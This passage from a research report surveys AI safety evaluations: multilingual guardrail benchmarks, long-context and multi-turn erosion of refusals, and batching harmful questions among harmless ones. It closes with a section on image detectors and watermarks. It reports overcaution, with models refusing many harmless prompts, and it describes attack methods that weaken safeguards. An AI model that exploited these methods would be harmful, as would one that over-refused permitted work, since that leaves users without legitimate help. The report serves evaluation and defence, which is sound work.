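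The institutes started with 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They produced more than 6,000 translations by hand or by machine and had native speakers check the translations. Human annotators then decided whether each response was acceptable, and their verdict overrode an automated grader's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The lowest rates, around 50%, were for jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one of the models. Japanese and Korean are not short of training data, so a lack of it can't be the whole explanation.

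The pattern reversed on privacy, where English was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because with 148 privacy prompts per language, the best of nine languages would often beat English by a few points by chance.

Small differences between languages in this exercise mean little. The institutes scored a single run per language, and most languages had only a few annotators, so one strict annotator could make a language look worse. The institutes attribute more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences between responses. However, responses also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so rambling or invented text could lower the score without being dangerous. Annotators saw more such text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. The Cantonese test covered only privacy and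 intellectual property, so its average cannot be compared with those of languages whose tests also included the jailbreaking prompts.

The same network later tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Its *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) tested two agents in nine languages, using 156 tasks per language that involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. The first agent did best in English, but the second did not, and there was no consistent pattern across languages and types of risk.

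This is weak evidence that language makes no difference to agents. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40%, the uncertainty is about 8 percentage points either way. In some scenarios, an agent also failed if it couldn't operate a tool, and mistakes in translating the tools' code made that more likely.

### Separating the language from the prompt

A low safety score in Swahili could mean that the model is weaker in Swahili, that Swahili is harder for every model, or that a few odd prompts pulled down the average. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses exam results to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Here, the AI models replace the pupils and the harmful prompts replace the questions.

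The researchers ran 315 prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations, ten times each, for about 1.9 million responses. Each configuration is one of 16 commercial models at a particular setting of randomness. The formula for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

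| Term | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How robustly safe the model is in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is in English |
| γ | Language | How much harder the language is for all models and prompts |
| τ | Prompt and language | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
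| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose an invented model has θ = 3 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero, the probability of a safe response is σ(3), or 95%. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.2) and the language is slightly harder for every model (γ = 0.3), the probability falls to σ(2.5), or 92%. If this prompt also has τ = 2.5 in Swahili, the probability drops to σ(0), or 50%. An evaluator who sees such a high τ should check that prompt and its translation before attributing the drop to the model's Swahili.

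The responses alone don't show how much of the difficulty comes from γ and how much from τ. If every prompt is a little harder in one language, either term could account for the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages, and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values are small.

In simulations, this way of choosing anchors worked well when some prompts were harder outside English and others were easier. It failed when half of all prompts were harder outside English and none were easier. In that case, 60% of the chosen anchors had a gap, which is worse than picking at random. The model is therefore less reliable for judging a whole language than for flagging unusual prompts.

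English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These cases are not independent, since they include four versions of xAI's Grok and one DeepSeek model, each at four settings. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. Across all its configurations, Grok failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, whereas OpenAI's GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

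On a second benchmark, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones among the 22, so whether English is more or less safe than other languages depends on the prompts as well as the model.

A model could also look safe in Bengali because it doesn't understand Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok by having another model look for responses that showed a failure to understand the prompt's language, which it found in only 2.2% of cases. Leaving those out changed each language's safety failure rate by less than a percentage point. Javanese, for example, rose from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below English at 22.3%. This rules out obvious confusion but not shallow understanding, because the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, even if the model had recognised only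 a single alarming word.

Low-resource languages stood out in the results for individual prompts. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. The largest gaps tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons. Responses in low-resource languages, which tend to be evaluators' main concern, also varied more over the ten repetitions, so a single run is least reliable there.

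The fitted model can also rank prompts by risk in a language that was not in its data. When the researchers left out one language at a time, the fitted model scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The best of the simpler predictors, each model's average safety in the remaining languages, scored 0.701. Evaluators still need to measure the failure rate in the new language, because a good ranking of prompts doesn't provide it.

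### Literal translation, adaptation or native authorship

Every comparison of languages depends on how the evaluators obtained their prompts. There are three main options:

| Method | What stays comparable | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | The request, word for word | Tone, local context and harms that the English authors didn't think of |
| Adaptation by native speakers | The type of harm and the shape of the request | Harms with no English counterpart |
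| Native authorship | Little, unless the authors also write matching English versions | A direct comparison with other languages |

Literal translation is the cheapest method, but even established benchmarks contain mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, native speakers rated 945 of the prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%. In one case, a question about stealing a car became a question about warming one up in Bengali, and 57% of the responses counted as failures. Bad translations thus produce some extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ over the whole dataset.

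It is hard to predict whether translation errors will raise or lower a failure rate. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats its results from machine-translated prompts as a lower bound on the failure rate, on the grounds that fully localized prompts cause more failures. The Bengali example suggests that translation errors can also raise the rate.

A perfectly translated prompt can still test the wrong thing. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution, in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ. In the institutes' joint exercise, a Cantonese prompt about copying a poem no longer tested copyright because the annotators applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired. Translated benchmarks also inherit the kinds of harm that their English source covers, as *XL-SafetyBench* (2026)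 points out.

Adaptation fixes some of this by changing names, places and institutions. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that combines text with images, native speakers also adjusted the level of politeness. This level affects how severe a harm seems, and machine translation consistently gets it wrong.

Prompts adapted to a local setting don't necessarily produce more failures than plain translations. Neuwinger and colleagues built a large set by automatically translating prompts and then inserting local references where they fitted. Meta's Llama 3.3 failed on 5.3% of the plain translations and 2.6% of the localized versions. Apertus 8B, a small Swiss model, failed on 10.1% and 12.2%. The localized set is smaller and includes only prompts where a local reference made sense, so each model's two rates come from different mixes of prompts.

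Tests written by native authors cover subjects that translated tests would not include. *XL-SafetyBench* defines 25 types of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, platforms and laws. But if Thai and Burmese authors write about different subjects, a gap between the Thai and Burmese results may reflect the subjects they chose.

Tasawong and colleagues handled this problem well by having annotators write prompts on 1,338 local topics, each in both their own language and English, so that the topic stayed constant while the language changed. Classifiers scored about 6 points lower in the local languages. They still did well overall on these prompts, so a local name or festival doesn't cause many errors when the intent is clear.

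For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), experts on South Asia wrote 500 prompts in English on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 Indic languages. A model's responses to a given prompt received the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

That sounds worse than it is, because all 12 languages have to agree. If each language independently matched the usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would agree on only about 12% of prompts. Randomness in the models' responses and errors by the automated grader would add to the disagreement even if language had no effect. The refusals of harmless prompts are more worrying. They reached 61.6% for an old Mistral model in Punjabi, and a count of harmful responses alone would not have shown them.

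### How far the rule of thumb holds

The best recent evidence on open models comes from Neuwinger and colleagues, who took 200 harmful English prompts and translated them into as many as 59 other languages. They also measured how often each model refused similar but harmless prompts:

| Model | Failure rate, original English | Failure rate, translated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
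| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo's results fit the rule perfectly, Llama's contradict it, and Qwen's show almost no difference. GPT-OSS is nearly as safe as Qwen in every language but refuses almost a third of the harmless prompts. That refusal rate is probably too high, because human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

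The direction of the gap can also differ between models from the same developer. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* tested an older and smaller model from the same Llama family with prompts from the same original benchmark. The model failed on none of 75 English prompts and on 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The two studies used different translations and graders, which may explain part of the contrast. Results also depended on the grader in *AfriGuard* (2026), where models refused fewer unsafe prompts in most of ten African languages than in English. A second grader found more refusals in the African languages than the first did, perhaps because it could read longer responses in full.

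Wrongful refusals seem to be getting rarer, at least for ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

A good result in English doesn't guarantee safety in other languages. Olmo had no failures on 200 English prompts but failed on nearly 14% of their translations. The gap varies greatly between models, so a figure from 2023 can't replace a test of the current model.

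Training data volume is a poor basis for ranking languages by risk. Japanese and Korean had some of the weakest results in the institutes' exercise, and classifiers performed poorly on Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. Low-resource languages still deserve extra testing because their results vary more between runs and more of their prompts show unexpected gaps.

Much less is known about harms specific to one culture. The same is true of the strongest commercial models, because filters can block the prompts before they reach the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing dataset meets all three requirements of being natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. Until one does, evaluators can't cleanly separate the effect of a language from the effect of translating prompts into it.

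## Comparing safety across input and conversation lengths

Length is easier to isolate than language, because an evaluator can make a prompt longer without changing the request inside it. In the running example, the model failed four times as often on long prompts as on short ones in English (2% vs. 0.5%) and two and a half times as often in Swahili (20% vs. 8%). Length may not have caused the extra failures, since people who paste in long documents may also ask for different things.

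Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. A model's context is all the text it processes when producing a reply: the developer's instructions, earlier messages, pasted documents and the output of any software tools. The longest context a model accepts is its context window, which grew from about 2,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 to 2 million in xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Swahili text usually takes more tokens than its English translation, so evaluators who compare languages should decide whether "long" means many words or many tokens.

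Short test prompts miss much of what happens in longer use. In a long document, the harmful request may be one sentence in a hundred pages. During a long agent run, tool output builds up between the user's instruction and the agent's next action. In a long conversation, the model's own earlier replies become part of its input, including any in which it complied with a harmful request. Yet *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports that developers do most safety training on short, single-prompt examples.

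### Agents with long contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless multi-step tasks with simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task description. The filler was random tokens, unrelated fiction, text on the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. They used the version of each task with the most detailed instructions so that difficulty would not obscure the effect of length.

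With random filler after the task, the results were:

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Performance on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit |
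| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test | Stayed very high |

Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, which is no more than 5% of its advertised window. How far its refusal rate fell is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section reports that the rate halved.

The type and position of the filler also affected the results. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction as filler, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated faster when the filler came after the task, which puts more text between the instruction and the agent's actions.

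These models are now old, and random tokens look nothing like the code and logs in a real agent run, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to current agents. The more useful finding for evaluators is that the same filler made one model refuse more and another refuse less, so they can't use a length effect measured on one model to predict the effect on another.

### Why more refusals can come without more safety

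GPT-4.1-nano refused about eight times as many harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens as it did without filler, but this may not mean it became safer. Its performance on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. An agent may decline a task because it has lost track of it.

A rough calculation separates the effect of refusals from that of lost ability. The share of harmful tasks that the agent did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, which alone would cut completed harm to 63% of its earlier level. The loss of ability, judged by the harmless tasks, would halve that to 32%. This is close to the observed threefold drop, so lost ability accounts for at least as much of the drop as refusals do. The calculation is rough because agents can earn partial credit before they refuse and may also refuse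 some harmless tasks.

Grok 4 Fast shows the opposite problem. As the context grew, it refused fewer harmful tasks but also completed fewer of them, because it could no longer complete many tasks of any kind. An evaluator who counted only completed harmful tasks would miss the drop in refusals. A later version that handled long contexts well but refused no more often would complete more of the harmful tasks.

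The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that gathers information for a fraud before refusing to carry it out has already helped with it. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, and that share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

### Long conversations

Salmani and Lewis measured how safety changes when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful goal. They tested three open models on two opening requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user, and the guard classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

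For short conversations, the researchers built ten trees for each model and opening request. Both sides produced two alternative messages at every step, so each tree contained 2,048 conversations. For longer conversations, a full tree would be too large to build, so they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

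| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began by the second or third reply. In one Llama tree, the share of safe replies fell from nearly 100% to roughly 45% by depth 11. The first-reply figures are imprecise because each tree has only two first replies. Ten trees give 20, and a score of 100% on 20 replies is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. This imprecision is far too small to explain the later drops. A bigger limitation is that the thousands of conversations cover only two requests, so they provide little evidence about how models respond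 to other requests.

Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline. As a conversation continues, turns, user messages and the model's concessions all accumulate together. By the classifier's labels, the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time while the model's replies became less safe, so more openly harmful messages can't fully explain the decline. But a message that looks harmless on its own can still pursue the original goal. The classifier may also judge a reply more harshly when the conversation around it is hostile.

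### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic's 2026 system cards compare single messages with whole conversations. For the conversations, its policy experts describe a user's persona, goals and tactics, and a Claude model writes the user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports results both without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and with the one used in its claude.ai app:

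| Model and risk area | Single messages, no system prompt | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June), suicide and self-harm | 98.80% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June), child safety | 99.95% | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September), child safety | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) | 100% |

Part of each gap arises because a conversation has many replies and a single failure is enough to fail it. If a model failed on 1% of replies, independently, 40% of conversations with 51 replies would contain a failure. At Sonnet 5's single-message rate for suicide and self-harm, however, conversations would need about 38 replies each for the pass rate to fall to 63%. The same calculation for Fable 5.1 on child safety gives about 170 replies. Compounding alone is therefore unlikely to explain gaps this large. The simulated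 users also try to steer the model towards harm, which makes the conversations harder than the single messages.

The reviewers' notes describe specific weaknesses. When a user mentioned something distressing early on, such as losing a job, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 recognized the risk about as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but was less consistent at acting on that knowledge later in the conversation. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The company lists sustaining a safety judgment over a long conversation as an area for improvement.

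The system prompt closed much of the gap for these two models, so developers who build on them without a system prompt get noticeably weaker protection. But a system prompt doesn't always help. Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately in 92% of child-safety conversations without a system prompt and in 85% on claude.ai.

Even these figures are one version behind. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1.

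### Several requests in one prompt

Some developers put several questions into one prompt to save the cost of repeating the same instructions. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this can undermine safety even when the prompt is short. The study tested three open models and three commercial ones (GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash). On a standard set of 100 harmful questions, the models gave harmful answers to under 1% on average when each question was asked alone. When a harmful question shared a prompt with harmless ones, the average was above 60%.

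On Llama 3.1 8B, prompts that batched several requests and averaged about 900 tokens produced harmful answers more often than an established long-context attack whose prompts were seven times as long, so length can't account for the batched prompts' higher rate. Evaluators should therefore record the number of requests in a prompt separately from its length.

Batching also affected guard classifiers. Llama Guard 4 detected 92% of the harmful questions when they came alone but only 27% in the largest batches. Llama Guard 4 also graded Salmani and Lewis's conversations, and graders can make different errors on long transcripts than on short ones.

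The weakness appears to be fixable. Kim and colleagues used only 500 examples to train two of the open models to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones when handling batches. The rate of harmful answers fell below 1%, and the models still handled harmless batches about as well as before. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so current commercial models may behave differently.

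### A test that isolates length

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors, so evaluators can see what each contributes. Here the factors are the amount of filler, its relevance to the request and the position of the request. Each harmful request also needs a matched harmless task that requires the same skills. For example, a request to write a fraudulent email that claims to be from a bank could be matched with a request to write a genuine payment reminder.

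Suppose that a model with no filler gives usable harmful help in 2% of cases and completes 92% of the harmless tasks. The grid below has invented results, with harmful help first and completed harmless tasks second:

| Filler and position | 10,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, request first | 2% / 90% | 4% / 85% | 3% / 45% |
| Relevant, request last | 2% / 91% | 4% / 90% | 9% / 88% |
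| Irrelevant, request first | 2% / 90% | 2% / 84% | 1% / 40% |
| Irrelevant, request last | 2% / 91% | 2% / 90% | 3% / 89% |

At 100,000 tokens with the request last, relevant filler raises the rate of harmful help from 2% to 9%, while irrelevant filler raises it only to 3%. The content of the filler matters more than its length. With relevant filler and the request first, the rate is only 3%, but the model also completes only 45% of the harmless tasks. Dividing the rate of harmful help by the rate of harmless completion roughly corrects for this lost ability, and gives 6.7% (3/45), compared with 2.2% (2/92) with no filler. The model's safeguards have weakened, but the uncorrected rate hides most of the change because the model is also worse at completing tasks.

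Recording refusals as well distinguishes more cases. As the context grows, the likely readings are:

| Harmful help | Refusals of harmful requests | Harmless tasks completed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Fall | Steady | Safeguards weaken |
| Falls | Rise | Steady | The model is safer at this length |
| Falls | Rise | Falls | Confusion or general over-refusal, as with GPT-4.1-nano |
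| Falls | Fall | Falls | Lost ability hides weaker safeguards, as with Grok 4 Fast |
| Rises | Steady | Rises | The filler helps with the task, harmful or not |

If all four rows of the grid change together, length is the most likely cause. A difference between "request first" and "request last" at the same length points to position instead. Evaluators can study batching by comparing prompts of equal length that contain one request or several.

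Conversations need a different comparison. The model receives the same final request after its real history, after an unrelated harmless conversation of equal length, and with no history. If failures are common only after the real history, the cause is the content of that history rather than its length. Replacing the model's earlier concessions with refusals shows how much those concessions contributed. The final request has to make sense by itself, or the version with no history will be meaningless.

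The full grid has 13 conditions, including the one without filler, and each needs a harmful and a harmless version. With 100 pairs of requests, that is 2,600 prompts and 128 million tokens of filler. The filler would cost about $1,000 at Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, which is $8 per million input tokens. The right number of pairs depends on how small a difference the evaluators need to detect. Agent runs cost far more because the model processes its context again at every step. Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-5 on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens, partly because of cost. Evaluators with a small budget can drop the 50,000-token column, but they should keep the harmless tasks because they can't tell a safer model from a less capable one without them.

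## Comparing detectors and watermarks across kinds of images

Averages hide failures in image tools too. Platforms and newsrooms have two main tools for recognizing AI-generated images. A detector examines a finished image and guesses whether AI made or altered it. A watermark is a hidden signal that the developer of an image generator adds to each image and that a matching program can read later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google has added to more than ten billion images and video frames.

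Anyone can run a detector on any image, but the result is only a guess. A watermark can also identify which company's system made the image, but only if the generator added one. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a photograph is genuine.

### Measuring two kinds of error

Both tools can miss an AI image or wrongly flag a genuine one, so a single failure rate isn't enough. Recall is the share of AI images that a detector flags, or of watermarked images in which the reader finds the watermark. The false positive rate is the share of genuine or unmarked images that the tool wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

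balanced accuracy = (recall + 100% − false positive rate) / 2

On this measure, a tool that guesses at random gets 50%, and so does one that flags everything. With plain accuracy, a tool that flags everything can score higher. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images in *VendorBench-100*. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that called every image fake would have an accuracy of 79%.

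Most tools give each image a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the threshold may be too high or too low. Deshmukh and colleagues found several detectors that ranked images well but performed worse at their default thresholds.

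### Detectors on images that circulated as news

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most demanding recent test of detectors. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The collection is built around news events and false claims, and nearly half of its AI images come from five fact-checking sites. Most earlier test sets, by contrast, came from image generators or from communities that share AI art.

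The researchers ran ten visual detectors, which look for traces of generation in the image itself, on this set and on eight older ones. All ten recognized far fewer AI images on the new set, with recall between 21 and 70 percentage points below their averages on the older sets. Accuracy on genuine photographs improved for five of the ten. Here are five of the detectors, with each older figure averaged over the eight sets:

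| Detector | Recall, older sets | Recall, new set | False positives, older sets | False positives, new set | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 50.8% | 29.7% | 12.8% | 14.1% | −11.2 points |
| Effort | 60.0% | 28.0% | 42.1% | 20.7% | −5.3 points |
| B-Free | 79.9% | 36.3% | 6.1% | 3.1% | −20.3 points |
| OmniAID | 85.8% | 30.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% | −28.4 points |
| PE-518 | 92.7% | 22.8% | 2.7% | 1.7% | −34.4 points |

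Effort held up best of all ten detectors on balanced accuracy, but its recall fell by 32 points, compared with 21 for DRCT. Effort had become less likely to flag any image, AI or genuine, so the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flagged also fell, by 21 points. In the balanced accuracy score, this gain offset two-thirds of the loss in recall.

Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on AI images and on genuine ones, giving each slice half the weight. Few platforms have that mix. If 1% of 100,000 uploaded images were AI-generated, then at its rates on the new set, Effort would flag 280 of the 1,000 AI images and about 20,500 genuine photographs. B-Free would flag 363 AI images and about 3,100 genuine ones. These counts can't be calculated from balanced accuracy alone, because they depend on the separate error rates for AI and genuine images.

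Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix most of these detectors, because they also got worse at ranking AI images above genuine photographs. PE-518's AUROC fell from an average of 98.6% to 56.6%. It still caught about a fifth of the AI images with very few false alarms. Excluding those images from the AUROC implies that each AI image it missed had only about a 44% chance of scoring above a genuine photograph, compared with 50% for random scoring.

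WildAIGC-Bench is a convenience sample of documented cases, and it probably overstates how hard AI images are to detect in general, because images that have already fooled people are more likely to be fact-checked. The genuine photographs come mostly from large news organizations and the AI images from other websites, so file quality may also differ between the two classes. For these reasons, 23% or 36% shouldn't be treated as a detector's recall on all AI images. These limitations don't weaken the finding for someone checking suspicious news pictures, which are the kind of image in the benchmark.

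### Two meanings of "in the wild"

*Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, February 2026), an earlier paper, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Zhou, He and colleagues built a detector from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model from Meta that turns a picture into a list of numerical features. They left DINOv3 unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, which adds up the features with different weights. They trained it on genuine photographs and images from one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4.

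This simple detector averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy on four "in the wild" sets, whose images came from the internet rather than a laboratory. More elaborate detectors did much worse. One of them, OMAT, scored 94.6% on GenImage, a standard laboratory set, but averaged 63.6% on the four internet sets.

The two papers' results agree where they overlap. OmniAID also builds on DINOv3, and in the tests by Yu and colleagues it scored 93.7% on Chameleon and 98.6% on WildRF, two of the four sets that Zhou's team used. It scored 62.5% on WildAIGC-Bench. The scores differ because Chameleon comes from sites where people show off AI art, while WildAIGC-Bench contains pictures that mostly had to pass as photographs of real events. Neither paper reports how the simple DINOv3 classifier does on WildAIGC-Bench, so it might do better there than OmniAID.

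DINOv3 may do well on AI art because its training data, gathered from the web, included a lot of it. When Zhou and colleagues swapped in a version trained only on satellite images, recall on Chameleon fell from 89.5% to 12.1%. They take this as proof that DINOv3 does well because of its exposure to AI images, but the satellite version's training data also lacked ordinary photographs of people or streets. The experiment shows that the training data matters, but not which part of it.

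Their own tests also showed weaknesses that matter for news pictures. After images had passed through social media apps, the DINOv3 classifier's recall fell from 93.0% to 71.2%, while its accuracy on genuine photographs rose from 95.1% to 98.0%. Effort showed the same pattern. The DINOv3 classifier also detected only 45% to 61% of images in which AI had altered one region. Both problems probably contribute to the low scores on WildAIGC-Bench, but they are unlikely to explain them fully, because OmniAID's recall there was only 31%.

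*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes earlier tests on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Open-source detectors lost 45% to 50% of their AUROC on it, and no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells a detector that now reaches an AUROC of 91.5% on the same images. That detector still does better on laboratory images, reaching 99.1% on a set from 21 known generators.

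### Local edits and surrounding text

A local edit leaves most of a photograph genuine, so a detector that judges the whole image has little evidence of the edit. WildAIGC-Bench includes 20 edited photographs and their originals. In one pair, someone removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a storefront to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the edit and accepts the original. Flipping a coin for each image would get about five of the 20 pairs right. PE-518 got none, and the best of the 24 systems tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, got eight.

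The eight general-purpose AI models in the study, including Gemini, averaged 73.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the visual detectors, partly because they can use knowledge of the world. One identified a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake based on the fact that the sign had survived the fire in question. Stronger models have come out since, so current models may score higher.

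The general-purpose models also read any text around an image. For 126 AI images, the researchers tested both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5 points but lowered the general-purpose models' by 13. Recall for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell from 62% to 34%. The drop was greatest when the crop removed both a visible AI label and the text of the claim. A test that uses whole posts may therefore measure how well a model reads captions, and its results won't apply to a service that receives only the picture.

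### Why a watermark depends on the image

Image content affects watermarks differently, because the developer chooses the signal in advance. The signal must be too faint for people to notice but strong enough for a program to find. Small changes in brightness disappear among leaves or gravel but can show up as blotches in a clear sky or a plain drawing. A developer can weaken the signal in flat areas, but that makes it harder to recover.

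Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2025), in *Where is the Watermark?*, measure texture by entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with brightness i. A patch of one uniform shade has an entropy of 0, and a patch that uses all 256 brightness levels equally has an entropy of 8 bits. Entropy does not depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a smooth gradient in an evening sky can score as high as gravel. In some experiments, the researchers marked only the blocks whose entropy was above the image's median.

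Flat areas can also cause false alarms, for example in their watermark, MELB. MELB divides an image into blocks of 96 by 96 pixels and calculates 144 coarse brightness values for each colour in a block. A secret key splits the range of possible values into "green" and "red" intervals. To mark a block, the program moves every red value to a nearby green interval. About half the values in an unmarked block should be green by chance, so the watermark reader flags a block if at least 82 of the 144 are green. This should happen in no more than about 5% of unmarked blocks.

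That calculation treats the 144 values as independent coin flips. In a completely flat block the values are identical, so they all fall into the same green or red interval, and the chance of a false alarm is about 50%. Real images lie between these two cases. Bulychev and colleagues found that the reader flagged 17% to 19% of the area of unmarked images, more than three times the nominal 5%.

The same issue affects watermarks that carry a string of bits. In the comparison by Bulychev's team, a 32-bit watermark counts as present if at least 24 bits match. If the bits read from an unmarked image behave like independent fair coin flips, the chance of 24 or more matches is 0.35%. Being able to calculate a false positive rate in advance is an important advantage over detectors. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK* that detectors offer no such theoretical guarantee and struggle with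 unfamiliar data.

But the guarantee depends on the assumption about unmarked images. Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025) state this assumption for their own method in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*. The vector that the watermark reader extracts from an unmarked image, real or synthetic, must be equally likely to point in any direction. They found that their calculated false positive rates were valid, but that those of Tree-Ring, a well-known watermark, were not. Such a guarantee is also marginal, so it can hold on average over all images and still fail for flat ones.

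Watermarks that steer the random choices a generator makes while creating an image have another limit. Some proofs that such a watermark will be detected apply only if those choices are random enough. If the prompt almost completely determines the image, there is little left to steer. The texture of the finished image is only a rough guide to how random the choices were.

### Photographs, generated images and paintings

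Researchers commonly test watermarks on photographs from MS-COCO, AI-generated images from DiffusionDB and paintings from WikiArt. Bulychev's team also used images from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The first two columns of results below come from a version of MELB that marks the whole image. The last column comes from a version with a stronger signal in the more textured half of the image. In that column, an image counts as marked if the watermark reader flags at least half of the blocks it checks.

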